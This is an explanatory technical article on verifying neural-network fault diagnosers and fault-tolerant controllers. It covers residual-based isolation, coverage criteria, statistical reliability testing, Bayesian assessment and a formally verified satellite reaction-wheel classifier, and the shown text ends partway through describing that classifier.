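# Verifying neural-network fault diagnosers and fault-tolerant controllers in autonomous systems

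## What a fault diagnoser does and what verifying it means

A fault diagnoser is software that reads a machine's sensors and reports whether a component is faulty and, if so, which one. Aircraft, cars, gas turbines and industrial robots use fault diagnosers, partly for safety and partly so that operators can stop or repair a machine before it breaks. Research on automatic diagnosis with mathematical models began in the early 1970s, and chemical plants and aerospace were among the first applications. *Model Based Diagnosis of Technical Processes* (Nyberg and Frisk, 2020) reports that diagnosis can now take up more than half of the software that manages a car engine. A fault-tolerant controller keeps a machine working, perhaps less well, after a component develops a fault.

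Engineers have built both fault diagnosers and fault-tolerant controllers with neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers (weights) that training adjusts to fit example data. Networks are attractive because nobody can list in advance every fault a complex machine may suffer, and a network may give a useful answer to a pattern of sensor readings for which nobody wrote a rule. But a conventional software check needs such a list, because it starts from a written statement of what the program must do in each case.

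### From a sensor reading to a response

The International Federation of Automatic Control's glossary, *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management*, defines a fault as an unpermitted deviation of a system property from its acceptable condition, and a failure as a permanent loss of the ability to perform a required function. A worn bearing that still turns is a fault, and the seized motor it eventually causes is a failure. A component usually has several fault modes, or ways of being faulty. For example, a drone's motor can lose electrical power, overheat or shed its propeller.

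The flight computer sends a throttle command to a small circuit, the electronic speed controller, which drives one of those motors and reports the current it draws. For example, the motor might be drawing about 10 amperes in a hover when the reading suddenly drops to 1. Fault detection is deciding that the drop means something is wrong, rather than that it came from a gust or a noisy sample. Fault isolation determines what is wrong and where. The reading alone is not enough for this, because a broken wire, a lost propeller (a motor with nothing to push draws little current) and a defective current sensor can all produce it. Fault identification, in the glossary's sense, then determines the size of the fault and how it develops over time. Diagnosis usually means all three steps, although some engineers use the word only for the steps after detection. A misdiagnosis is any wrong output, whether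 a missed fault, a false alarm or the wrong fault named.

The response comes last, and it can go wrong even after a correct diagnosis. In PX4, an open-source drone autopilot, a failure detector monitors the current and also raises a flag when a speed controller stops sending telemetry or reports a fault. The recovery software reacts to the flag, and one of its settings runs a motor backwards. PX4's *Motor Failure Recovery* warns that the autopilot does not check whether the speed controller can reverse. If the controller cannot, the motor pushes forwards at around half throttle, which the documentation says is worse than stopping it.

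### Thresholds, physical models and trained networks

The oldest design compares signals with fixed limits. ArduPilot, another open-source autopilot, has such a rule for aircraft that take off vertically. According to ArduPilot's *VTOL Motor Thrust Loss Detection*, the software warns if the vehicle sinks for one second at or near full throttle while it is nearly level and following its attitude commands well. The warning includes the number of the motor most likely at fault. Anyone can read the rule and challenge it. But one limit rarely suits all conditions, so designers often store different thresholds for different speeds and altitudes.

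A second design predicts what a sensor should read and subtracts the prediction from the measurement. The difference is called a residual, r = y − ŷ, where y is the measurement and ŷ is the model's prediction. Ideally r is zero in a healthy machine, but in practice noise and model errors keep it away from zero. *Isolation and Localization of Unknown Faults Using Neural Network-Based Residuals* (2019) notes that a statistical test is needed to determine when the change is significant. ArduPilot's *EKF Failsafe* describes a simple case in which the satellite-navigation position jumps while the accelerometers register no sudden acceleration. The software then lowers its confidence in the position estimate, and if confidence falls low enough, it triggers a protective response.

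Several residuals together can isolate a fault. Nyberg and Frisk use a machine with one actuator command u and two sensors. In the healthy state, y₁ = 2u and y₂ = 4u + 1. This gives two residuals, r₁ = y₁ − 2u and r₂ = y₂ − 4u − 1. Eliminating u gives a third, r₃ = 2y₁ − y₂ + 1, which does not depend on the command.

| Faulty part | r₁ | r₂ | r₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor 1 | non-zero | zero | non-zero |
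| Sensor 2 | zero | non-zero | non-zero |
| Actuator | non-zero | non-zero | zero |

With u = 3, the healthy readings are 6 and 13. If the actuator delivers only 2.5, the readings fall to 5 and 11, so r₁ = −1, r₂ = −2 and r₃ = 0, which matches the actuator row. The readings are also 5 and 11 if the actuator is healthy but sensor 1 reads low by 1 and sensor 2 reads low by 2. These two simultaneous sensor faults have the same signature as a single actuator fault, and software cannot distinguish the two cases from these readings. Combinations of faults therefore need their own analysis, even when each fault is easy to isolate on its own.

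The third design replaces the written rule or the physical equations with a trained network. Khorasgani et al. (2021), in *Data-driven Residual Generation for Early Fault Detection with Limited Data*, distinguish two versions. The first is a classifier, which learns from recordings labelled "healthy", "worn bearing" and so on, and assigns one of those labels to each new recording. The second learns only how the healthy machine behaves and then produces residuals, much as a physical model would. It needs no fault data, which is a considerable advantage where real faults are rare, but a departure from normal does not by itself show which part is faulty. Detection is a yes-or-no decision, and the *Fault Detection and Isolation Tools (FDITOOLS) User's Guide* (2017) describes isolation as significantly more difficult.

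### Controllers that compensate without a diagnosis

An adaptive controller changes its parameters during operation to reduce the error it measures. It may restore control of a damaged aircraft without computing which part is damaged.

As a simplified example, suppose a control surface produces b times the commanded effect, with b = 1 when it is healthy. The pilot asks for a response of 1, the controller multiplies this by a gain k, and the aircraft responds with bk, leaving an error of 1 − bk. After each step, the controller adds half the error to k. If damage cuts b to 0.5 when k = 1, the response drops to 0.5. The gain then rises to 1.25, then to about 1.44, and eventually settles at 2, where the aircraft responds as asked. A half-missing surface and an actuator that travels half as far as it should would both lead to k = 2, and nothing in the controller distinguishes the two faults.

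The same rule can also do harm. If the surface is stuck, b is zero, so the error stays at 1 and the gain grows at every step without limit. If damage has reversed the effect of the surface, so that b = −0.5, each correction makes the error a quarter larger. The adaptation can help only if b is positive, and the controller never checks this.

Nyberg and Frisk separate active fault tolerance, in which a detected fault triggers a change of controller, from passive fault tolerance, in which a single fixed controller copes with limited faults. An adaptive controller that changes without a diagnosis fits neither category neatly. For verification, it matters more whether the network stops learning before use. In *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software*, a review of 83 papers, Zhang and Li (2019) point out that a network trained only during development has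 fixed weights and behaves deterministically, so engineers may be able to analyse it before deployment. A network that keeps learning in operation also requires checks at run time. NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System, an experimental controller for damaged aircraft, combined both kinds of training.

### Verification, validation and the conventional chain

In its guidance for systems engineers, NASA describes verification as proof, by test, analysis, inspection or demonstration, that a product meets each "shall" statement in its requirements. Validation shows that the product does its intended job in its intended environment. For example, a requirement might be "the diagnoser shall report a stopped motor within half a second". A diagnoser that always reports within 0.4 seconds passes verification. But if the drone tips over 0.3 seconds after the motor stops, the diagnoser fails validation,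 and the defect is in the requirement, which allows too much time.

Requirements also differ in what they refer to. Tran and Xiang (2020), in *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems*, observe that a property of a network on its own usually concerns its output, whereas a property of a network that controls a machine usually concerns the machine's state, which also depends on physics. For example, a requirement to output the label *stopped motor* concerns only the software, while a requirement to keep the aircraft within 10 degrees of level concerns the software and the aircraft's physics together.

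Aviation has a well-developed chain of evidence for ordinary software. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) describes it under DO-178B, then the main standard for airborne software. Engineers write high-level requirements, refine them into low-level ones, then write code to implement those. They derive tests from the requirements and record which tests check each requirement. This practice, called requirements tracing, lets a reviewer see the evidence that the software meets any given requirement.

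Tests written from requirements can leave parts of the code untouched, and that code may do something the requirements don't call for. Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests have exercised. The weakest version, statement coverage, requires only that every statement run at least once. Suppose the rule is "if the current is below 2 amperes *and* the throttle is above 30 per cent, raise the flag", and the programmer types *or* instead of *and*. A test with a stopped motor at high throttle runs every statement and passes, but a drone idling on the ground, with low throttle and low current, would set off a false alarm.

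Modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, is a stricter measure that would catch this slip. The tests must show that each condition can change the outcome on its own. For this rule, that takes three tests, one with both conditions true, one with only the first false, and one with only the second false. A decision with n inputs needs at least n + 1 tests, while testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. For 36 inputs, that is at least 37 tests instead of roughly 69 billion. Hayhurst and colleagues report two logical expressions with 36 or more conditions in the software of five airborne units from 1995. NASA still calls for complete MC/DC of safety-critical code in its software guidance.

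Coverage is not sufficient evidence on its own. It is useful because each test also compares the result with a requirement, and because a person can read an uncovered branch and ask what it is for.

### Where a trained network breaks the chain

A trained network's code is a short loop of multiplications and additions that would be the same for a bearing diagnoser and a cat detector. Its behaviour is determined by weights learned from data. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer write in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the intended behaviour emerges from training without a full set of "shall" statements, and that engineers cannot trace a given weight back to a requirement. They add that structural coverage no longer distinguishes thorough testing from poor testing, because every input exercises all of the neurons to some degree and a single test can reach 100 per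 cent.

A small network illustrates the last point. Let x be the strength of a vibration, and let two neurons compute h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, x − 1). The output is h₁ − 3h₂ − 0.5, and a positive output means "worn bearing". At x = 0.3 the output is −0.2, so the network classifies the bearing as healthy, which we assume is correct. At x = 1.1 the output is 0.3, and the network correctly reports wear. This one test runs every line of code and activates both neurons. But at x = 2 the output is −1.5, and the network classifies a violently shaking bearing as healthy, as it does for every x above 1.25. Perhaps the training data contained no vibration that strong. Changing the weight −3 could fix the error, but no requirement specifies what that weight should be.

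To improve on code coverage for neural networks, *DeepXplore* (2017) proposed neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test activates beyond a chosen level. At the level it used, a handful of inputs could cover all of the code while neuron coverage remained below 34 per cent. Neuron coverage was still not very hard to satisfy, however. *Coverage Testing of Deep Learning Models using Dataset Characterization* (2019) recounts an earlier demonstration that reached complete neuron coverage starting from 25 randomly chosen images of handwritten digits.

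The evidence suggests that higher coverage is not a reliable sign that a test set finds more errors. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared several coverage measures with the number of distinct errors that test sets exposed, and concluded that coverage was not a good indicator. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) examined several measures, including one modelled on MC/DC. Across 200 test sets of 1,000 inputs each, that measure had a correlation of −0.54 with the share of adversarial inputs (inputs altered slightly to cause a wrong answer), so test sets with more adversarial inputs tended to score lower. These experiments used image classifiers, and a diagnoser that reads a dozen slow sensor signals may behave differently. Still, they give no reason to accept that neuron coverage does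 for neural networks what MC/DC does for conventional code.

### Counting the faults

If the weights cannot be read, the obvious alternative is to test every fault. A machine with 30 components, each with four fault modes, has 30 × 4 = 120 single faults. It has 435 pairs of components, each with 4 × 4 combinations of modes, which makes 6,960 double faults. It also has 4,060 sets of three components, each with 64 combinations, which makes 259,840 triple faults. Testing every case with up to three faulty components therefore means testing 266,920 cases.

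These labels leave out how severe each fault is. With just three severity levels for each faulty component, the total rises to about 7.1 million. Ten operating conditions, such as climb, cruise and heavy rain, bring it to about 71 million, and at one second of computing per case, simulating them all would take more than two years. Timing makes the number of possible cases infinite, because two faults can begin in either order and any interval apart.

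A test engineer could reasonably object that triple faults hardly ever happen, but this argument depends entirely on components failing independently. If they do, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a fault during a mission, about 3 missions in 100 would have a single fault, 4 in 10,000 a double fault and 4 in a million a triple fault. Dropping the triples would then remove over 97 per cent of the original list at little apparent risk. However, one short circuit in a shared power supply can disable several components at once, and a machine's designers may well not have thought of it.

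The count leaves out fault modes that nobody foresaw. If every component had one more mode than the engineers knew of, the true number of single, double and triple faults would be 518,525. A team that had worked through all 266,920 known cases would have covered about half of these, and the results would not show that the rest were missing.

### Three difficulties that are often merged

Learned diagnosers are hard to verify because of three problems with different remedies: there are too many known cases to test, some cases are unknown, and the correct answer lacks a precise definition. People often lump these problems together by saying "you cannot test everything".

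Ordinary software can also have too many known cases to test. In discussing ordinary avionics code, Hayhurst and colleagues warned that it is dangerous to draw conclusions about software quality without testing every possible input. Engineers can still justify testing fewer inputs in ordinary code. If a rule compares the current with 2 amperes, readings of 0.5 and 1.5 follow the same path through the program, so one test can reasonably stand for both. A network also divides its inputs into regions, but training decides where the boundaries fall, as the vibration example showed at 1.25. Until someone locates the boundary, a test at one point is weak evidence about nearby points. Formal verification addresses this difficulty directly, with a mathematical proof that covers a whole set of inputs at once. Statistical testing addresses it differently, and the amount of testing needed rises steeply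 with the reliability claimed.

Neither remedy helps with unknown cases, because a proof or a test sample covers only the inputs that someone has described. Conventional diagnosers face unknown faults too, and some handle them fairly well. ArduPilot's rule about sinking at full throttle, for example, responds to lost thrust whatever the cause, even one that nobody has listed. A network trained as a closed-set classifier must always output a label from its training data, so it will mislabel an unfamiliar fault. Networks that model healthy behaviour, or that can output "unknown", avoid this in principle, but they may raise alarms about healthy conditions that were absent from their training data.

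*Artificial Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems in Industrial and Transportation Domains*, by Perez-Cerrolaza, Abella and colleagues, uses a definition of robustness that covers both abnormal inputs, such as those from a failed sensor, and unknown inputs from unspecified conditions. Rejecting abnormal inputs is a safe policy for most software, but a diagnoser exists to interpret them, so a filter that discarded everything unusual would also discard the evidence of faults.

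The third difficulty is that the evidence can be ambiguous, even with a complete list and unlimited computing time. Nyberg and Frisk describe a circuit with a battery, a switch and a lamp, in which the switch can stick open or stick closed and the lamp can break. The operator sets the switch to open and the lamp is dark. Five of the six possible states of the circuit fit this observation, including "no fault". If the lamp is broken and the diagnoser outputs "no fault", a test that compares its output with the true state will count an error, yet no program could do better from those two observations. The requirement therefore has to specify what the diagnoser should output when the evidence is ambiguous, for instance all five explanations.

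In conventional development, somebody usually has to define what counts as a fault, because a programmer cannot code a rule that does not exist. A neural network can be trained without such a definition. The examples specify the intended function only implicitly, as Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues put it, and training still works when the examples disagree. Suppose one technician labels a bearing "worn" at 0.3 millimetres of play and another at 0.5. The network will settle on some boundary between the two, and a test set labelled by the same technicians will measure how closely it agrees with them, not whether the bearing was safe to fly.

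## How much testing a reliability claim needs

Engineers who cannot run every case can run a random sample and estimate how often the software will fail. The sample size depends on how rare a failure they want to rule out, not on how many cases exist, so the 71 million combinations counted above are no obstacle in themselves. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center calculated how long such a test would take for software that lives depend on, and concluded that it would take too long to carry out.

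### One failure in a billion missions

Treat the program as a black box that receives a stream of inputs and answers each one correctly or wrongly. Let p be the probability that it fails on any one input. It then handles one input correctly with probability 1 − p, and n inputs in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, provided that a failure on one input makes failure on the next neither more nor less likely. The probability of at least one failure is

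P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A program that receives K inputs an hour receives n = Kt inputs in t hours. When p is very small, P is almost exactly 1 − e^(−Kpt). The failure rate is Kp per hour, and the mean time to failure, μ, is 1/(Kp).

Butler and Finelli chose a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, at the strict end of the range historically required of life-critical systems. The mean time to failure, μ, must then satisfy 1 − e^(−10/μ) = 10⁻⁹, which gives μ = −10 / ln(1 − 10⁻⁹), or about 10¹⁰ hours. At ten inputs a second, a mission contains 360,000 inputs, so to meet the target the program must fail on fewer than 3 inputs in 10¹⁵.

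If testers run several copies at once, the average wait for the first failure is μ divided by the number of copies.

| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Testers of fault-tolerant systems can rarely afford more than ten copies. With 10,000 copies, the first failure takes 114 years on average, and even that test is too short because one failure is very little data. Butler and Finelli considered a pass mark that a program meeting the target would miss only 5 per cent of the time. If the test stops at the first failure, a program with ten times the target failure rate still passes more than half the time. Cutting that risk to about 1 per cent means waiting for the third failure, which takes 342 years on average.

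### Fixing bugs and voting between versions

Developers normally repair a program when it fails and then test it again. A reliability-growth model fits a curve to the failure rates of the successive versions and predicts the latest version's rate, so that developers don't have to test that version at length. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment by Nagel and Skrivan, in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.00077 as the experimenters removed bugs. A straight line through the logarithms of these figures fitted fairly well. The line reaches the target after 23 bugs have been removed, if it is extended downwards by eleven orders of magnitude. But testers would have to find the 23rd bug before they could remove it, and on average it would appear once in about 10¹⁴ inputs. Finding it would take some 340,000 years at a tenth of a second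 per input. The same calculation gave between 45,000 and 680,000 years for the experiment's other five programs.

The method suits neural networks even less, because retraining can change every weight, whereas a bug fix in ordinary code usually leaves most of the program unchanged. The failure rates of earlier versions may therefore be a poor guide to the next version's.

Another way to avoid the long test is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority answer. Suppose each version fails on one input in a million. If the versions fail independently, any two of them fail together on one input in 10¹². There are three pairs, so the vote goes wrong on about 3 inputs in 10¹². At one input a second, the chance of failure in an hour is then about 1 in 100 million. Testers would only have to establish the one-in-a-million figure for each version, which is feasible.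 Without independence, though, the chance of failure in an hour could be anything from zero to about 1 in 100.

It is reasonable to assume that hardware in separate boxes with separate power supplies fails independently. But programming errors come from human reasoning, and different people can make the same mistake. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed on an average of 7 inputs in 10,000, and they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

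Experiments can detect that versions tend to fail together only when joint failures are fairly common. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably show no joint failure. A tester who then assumed the versions fail independently would estimate the system's failure rate at 3 in 10 billion per hour, more than 300 times too low. Neural networks trained on the same recordings might well fail together, because their training data has the same gaps.

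### What the calculation assumes

The formula holds only if p stays constant during a mission. An adaptive controller breaks this assumption by design, because its program changes slightly as the mission goes on. If p changes, testers have to estimate it separately for each moment, which takes even more testing.

The test inputs must also occur with the same frequencies as in operation. A network that fails only in heavy rain will fail more often in Bergen than in Arizona, so its value of p differs between the two. Someone also has to decide whether each answer was right, which Butler and Finelli note can take much longer than running the program.

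They allow an exception for software that receives one input a day and that testers can run in a tenth of a second per input. Such software could meet the same target after about 1.3 years of testing. Flight-control software receives ten or more inputs a second, so the exception doesn't apply to it. A fault diagnoser fits both descriptions, because it makes decisions continuously but encounters a real fault only occasionally.

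### Counting missed faults

A diagnoser can miss a fault only when there is one, so engineers can count misses per fault rather than per hour. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of catching all n faults in a test is (1 − m)ⁿ. If m is 1 per cent or more, this chance is at most 0.99ⁿ. To keep it below 5 per cent, n must be at least ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1, so the test needs 299 faults. For a miss rate of 0.1 per cent, the same calculation gives 2,995 faults. As a rule of thumb, the number of faults needed in a test with no misses is about three divided by the miss rate.

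If a diagnoser reports every fault in a test of 299 independent faults, engineers can claim with 95 per cent confidence that its miss rate is below 1 per cent, or equivalently that its sensitivity (the share of real faults it reports) is above 99 per cent. The 95 per cent describes the test procedure, meaning that a diagnoser that misses 1 per cent of faults or more would pass at most one time in twenty.

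*Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes a test of this kind for software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. The software was required to fail at most once per thousand demands, a modest requirement because the reactor had other lines of defence. Showing this at 99 per cent confidence takes 4,603 demands without a failure, and the plan was to run 5,000. The utility company had a simulator that could produce demands with the same statistics as real ones, and everyone accepted that they could tell whether the software had responded correctly. To test a diagnoser this way, its developers would need a simulator that produces faults with the same statistics as real ones, and a way to tell whether each diagnosis is correct.

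A test that allows no misses will also often fail good diagnosers. One with a true miss rate of 0.5 per cent, half the permitted rate, would pass a test of 299 faults only 22 per cent of the time. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes a larger test that limits both the risk of passing a bad system and the risk of failing a good one. In this example, if the test used about 2,000 faults and allowed up to 12 misses, the good diagnoser would pass roughly 80 per cent of the time, while one that misses 1 per cent of faults would pass less than 5 per cent of the time.

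When software fails a zero-failure test, its developers will want to repair it and start again. Littlewood and Wright point out that software of any quality will eventually pass if the test can be repeated often enough. Their method instead takes the earlier failure into account when setting the length of the next test. In the reactor example, the first test requires 4,602 demands without failure. If the software fails on the 1,000th demand, the repaired version must handle 5,635 further demands without failing. If it fails on the last demand, the repaired version needs only 2,033 more. The rule assumes that the repair does not introduce a new and worse fault, which is doubtful for a retrained network.

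These figures hold only for the mix of faults in the test. Suppose a drone's diagnoser misses every overheating motor but catches every other fault, and overheating makes up 1 in 500 of the sampled faults. Its true miss rate for this mix is 0.2 per cent, so the claim of "below 1 per cent" is correct, and it has a 55 per cent chance of passing 299 tests without a miss. In a desert, where overheating might be one fault in five, the same diagnoser would miss 20 per cent of faults. Testing each fault mode separately avoids this problem, but it takes 120 × 299 = 35,880 tests for the machine with 120 single faults described earlier, and about 80 million for all 266,920 combinations of up to three faulty components. Severity and operating conditions still vary within each mode, so the results for each mode also depend on the mix tested, though to a lesser extent.

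The faults must also be independent. If 299 short test segments are cut from recordings of ten worn bearings, a diagnoser that recognises one segment from a bearing will probably recognise the rest. In the worst case, the segments amount to only ten independent tests, and passing all ten supports only the claim that the miss rate is below 26 per cent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, include the extreme case in their model, where every result repeats the first and any number of successes is only as much evidence as one.

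### Counting false alarms

False alarms have many more opportunities to occur. A diagnoser that makes ten decisions a second makes 360,000 in ten hours. With a false-alarm rate of one in a million and independent decisions, the chance of at least one false alarm during the flight is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)³⁶⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1 − e^(−0.36) ≈ 0.30.

Reducing this to 1 per cent would require a rate per decision below about 1 in 36 million. Where real faults are rare, most alarms can be false even if the false-alarm rate is low.

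Consecutive decisions are unlikely to be independent, because they use almost the same sensor data. A gust that causes one false alarm may well cause a hundred in a row. If false alarms always came in bursts of a hundred, the same rate of one in a million would affect only about 0.4 per cent of flights. The 30 per cent figure therefore does not apply to every diagnoser with that rate.

Ignoring dependence between decisions can also make a design look much better than it is. Suppose the diagnoser reports a fault only after three alarms in a row. If decisions were independent, the false-alarm rate would fall from one in a million to one in 10¹⁸. But if the disturbance lasts for a second, all three decisions go wrong together and the rule achieves very little. Assuming independence here is the same error as assuming that three versions of a program fail independently.

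Counting whole flights requires no assumptions about decisions within a flight. By the earlier formula, 299 ten-hour flights without a false alarm support the claim, at 95 per cent confidence, that false alarms occur on fewer than 1 per cent of flights. That is 2,990 hours of healthy operation, which is expensive but possible. The flights must still be independent and typical of later ones, so 299 flights over the same airfield in June would not be enough.

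### Smaller claims and other evidence

Butler and Finelli's argument rules out testing as evidence for extreme reliability targets, but not for moderate ones. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) calculates that 4.61 million successful tests support a failure probability of one in a million per test at 99 per cent confidence. His team at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory had tested an in-service control algorithm at 320 cases a second on each processor core, a rate at which 32 cores would finish in under eight minutes. For real-time software, where the claim is about failures per hour, the same formula requires 4.61 million hours of testing, which Ashmore accepts is barely plausible.

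Ashmore also suggests that if only a few million inputs should trigger a monitor, engineers could test all of them. This might work for a threshold rule with a handful of coarse readings, but a neural network that reads a dozen signals over several seconds has far too many possible inputs to test. His statistical claim assumes that the test inputs have the same distribution as future ones. If engineers are unsure of that distribution, he suggests testing with several.

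Passing a test also gives less assurance about the future than the word "confidence" may suggest. Littlewood and Wright use Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor assigns a probability to each possible failure rate and updates these probabilities from the test results. If the assessor initially treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the chance of n more successes after n successes is (n + 1)/(2n + 1). A diagnoser that has caught 299 faults in a row therefore has only about a 50 per cent chance of catching the next 299. To justify a higher figure, the assessor needs a reason, before testing begins, to expect a low failure rate.

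Such grounds might include good development practice, a record of reliable similar products, or a mathematical proof about part of the design. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining these with testing supports stronger claims than any one kind of evidence alone, but still falls well short of the most demanding targets. A record of similar products, for instance, helps only if the new product will operate under similar conditions.

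Conservative Bayesian inference combines an assessor's prior confidence with test results. An assessor rarely has good reasons for a complete set of starting probabilities, but may be able to defend one statement, such as "I am 90 per cent confident that the miss rate is at most 0.1 per cent". The method finds the set of starting probabilities that agrees with this statement and gives the lowest confidence after the test, and the assessor claims only that much. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako, 2025) applies the same idea to the probability that software will run without failure in future.

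Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, give a formula that is easy to apply to a diagnoser. Let a be the starting confidence that the miss rate is at most t, and let b be the higher rate that the assessor wants to rule out. After n faults without a miss, the lowest confidence consistent with the starting belief is

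C = a(1 − t)ⁿ / [a(1 − t)ⁿ + (1 − a)(1 − b)ⁿ].

In this worst case, a good diagnoser only just meets t and a bad one only just exceeds b, so the two are as hard as possible to tell apart. With a = 0.9, t = 0.1 per cent and b = 1 per cent, C reaches 95 per cent after 83 faults, compared with 299 in the ordinary test. With a starting confidence of a = 0.5, reaching 95 per cent takes 326 faults. If t equals b, the assessor wants to claim exactly what they already believed, and C stays at a however long the test runs.

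The reduction in testing therefore comes entirely from the starting belief. Salako and Muhammad suggest basing that belief on earlier tests, development records and comparable systems, and using formal methods to elicit expert judgement. This is harder for a neural network because requirements tracing and structural coverage, two of the usual reasons for trusting a development process, provide little assurance.

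The same work gives a practical reason to record misses and false alarms separately. Suppose an assessor has a minimum figure only for a monitor's total error rate. The assessor then cannot rule out that all of an accurate monitor's errors would be false alarms. If a miss occurs, the lowest justifiable confidence therefore drops to zero, and no number of later successes restores it. But if the log records only "one failure", the same calculation lets confidence recover after enough further successes. The less detailed log thus leads to the more favourable conclusion, even though the assessor used a cautious method. Evidence for a minimum rate of each type of error would let confidence recover with the detailed log too.

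Salako and Muhammad assume that future inputs come from the same stable conditions as the test, such as city driving on dry days within one range of speeds. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, relax this assumption for a self-driving car that moves from winter to summer conditions. The assessor must state how confident they are that the new conditions are no worse than the old. In a numerical illustration with 90 per cent confidence, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replaced only about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving added less and less. For a diagnoser, the assessor might have to state how confident they are that an ageing fleet will develop faults no harder to recognise than those of a new one, and it is not obvious what evidence would support this.

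### A proposed certificate for black-box AI

Levy and Perl (2026) return to the one-in-a-billion target in *Bounding the Black Box*. They suggest that a public authority set an acceptable failure probability and define the inputs it applies to. The developer would then estimate the network's failure probability by sampling, without needing access to its weights.

The procedure starts with an input that the network classifies correctly, such as an image of a pedestrian, and makes many slightly altered copies. For each copy, it records the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer. If these scores follow a normal distribution, perhaps after a mathematical transformation, the developer can fit the curve from the sample and calculate how often confidence in a wrong answer would exceed a chosen threshold, even if it never did in the sample. The results for many inputs are then averaged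 into an overall estimate, and Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the error of an average, supplies a safety margin.

The normal curve makes a small sample appear sufficient. Levy and Perl report that in tests on small collision-avoidance networks, the estimates differed from exact counts by less than 1 per cent. This is good evidence for ordinary failure rates, but it does not show that the curve is accurate far out in its tail, where a one-in-a-billion event lies. Levy and Perl also acknowledge that sampling may miss a narrow region of dangerous inputs.

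The worked example, an automatic emergency-braking system, includes no sample size or measured failure rate. A rough calculation suggests why the sample size matters. The developer needs at least ln(100) / (2 × 10⁻¹⁸), or about 2.3 × 10¹⁸, starting images to keep Hoeffding's margin to 10⁻⁹ or less at 99 per cent confidence. At a million images a second, that would take about 73,000 years. The example also sets its target per hour of operation but compares it with a probability per altered image. At ten images a second, one failure in a billion hours would require a failure rate per image 36,000 times lower than one in a billion.

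The procedure also starts only from inputs that the diagnoser already classifies correctly, so it measures how stable those correct answers are. If the diagnoser mislabels one worn-bearing recording in twenty, the calculation leaves those recordings out. Developers would still need a test like the 299-fault one to find the basic miss rate.

Levy and Perl state that the certificate covers only the conditions the authority defined and lapses if operation moves outside them. They propose a run-time monitor that would detect such a change and switch the vehicle to a safe fallback. The certificate would also not cover a kind of fault that the definition omitted, and the monitor would have to recognise such a fault as unfamiliar without any earlier example of it.

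## A satellite fault classifier checked by formal proof

Formal verification covers every input in a set, whereas random testing only samples them. *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a diagnoser for satellite reaction wheels. The researchers work at Thales, an aerospace and defence company, and at KTH, a technical university in Stockholm.

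A reaction wheel is a disc that an electric motor spins inside the satellite. When the motor speeds up the disc, the satellite turns the other way, so it can point a camera or an antenna without using fuel. Three wheels are enough to turn it in any direction, and satellites commonly carry a fourth. The bearings move almost constantly, and repair in orbit is usually impossible. In *Physics-Informed Detection of Friction Anomalies in Satellite Reaction Wheels*, a companion paper on the diagnoser's design, Penacho Riveiros, Bastianello and colleagues (2025) name Kepler and Dawn among the space missions that wheel failures compromised. They add that bearing friction usually changes before a wheel fails, so a diagnoser can look for that change.

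### From friction to one of thirteen labels

The software models the friction torque f, the twisting force that slows the wheel, as

f = d · sign(ω) + v · ω + noise,

where ω is the spin rate and sign(ω) is +1 or −1 depending on the direction of spin. The dry friction d comes from solid surfaces in contact and does not depend on speed. The viscous friction vω comes from the lubricant and grows with speed.

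Suppose a healthy wheel has d = 2 and v = 0.01, so that f is 3 at a spin rate of 100 and 4 at a spin rate of 200. If these values rise to 4 and 5, d has increased by 1. If they rise to 4 and 6, v has doubled. At a spin rate of 100, f is 4 in both cases, so the software needs data from more than one spin rate to tell them apart.

The diagnoser checks for four faults, which the study anonymises as A, B, C and D. Fault A raises the average dry friction, fault B raises the viscous friction, and faults C and D affect how the dry friction jumps. A healthy wheel's friction also jumps occasionally, for instance when oil collects in small pockets in the bearing, so the diagnoser has to analyse the pattern of jumps.

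To find the jumps, the software slides a short window along the recording and fits the friction model to the readings inside it. It marks a changepoint where the fit gets worse, then estimates d and v separately for each stretch between changepoints. Fault C produces a rise followed by a fall of about the same size, so the software looks for such pairs and records the size of each rise in the C histogram. It records all remaining jumps in the D histogram. For example, if the dry friction goes from 2.0 to 2.5, back to 2.0 and then to 2.3, the software records a rise of 0.5 in the C histogram and a jump of 0.3 in the D histogram.

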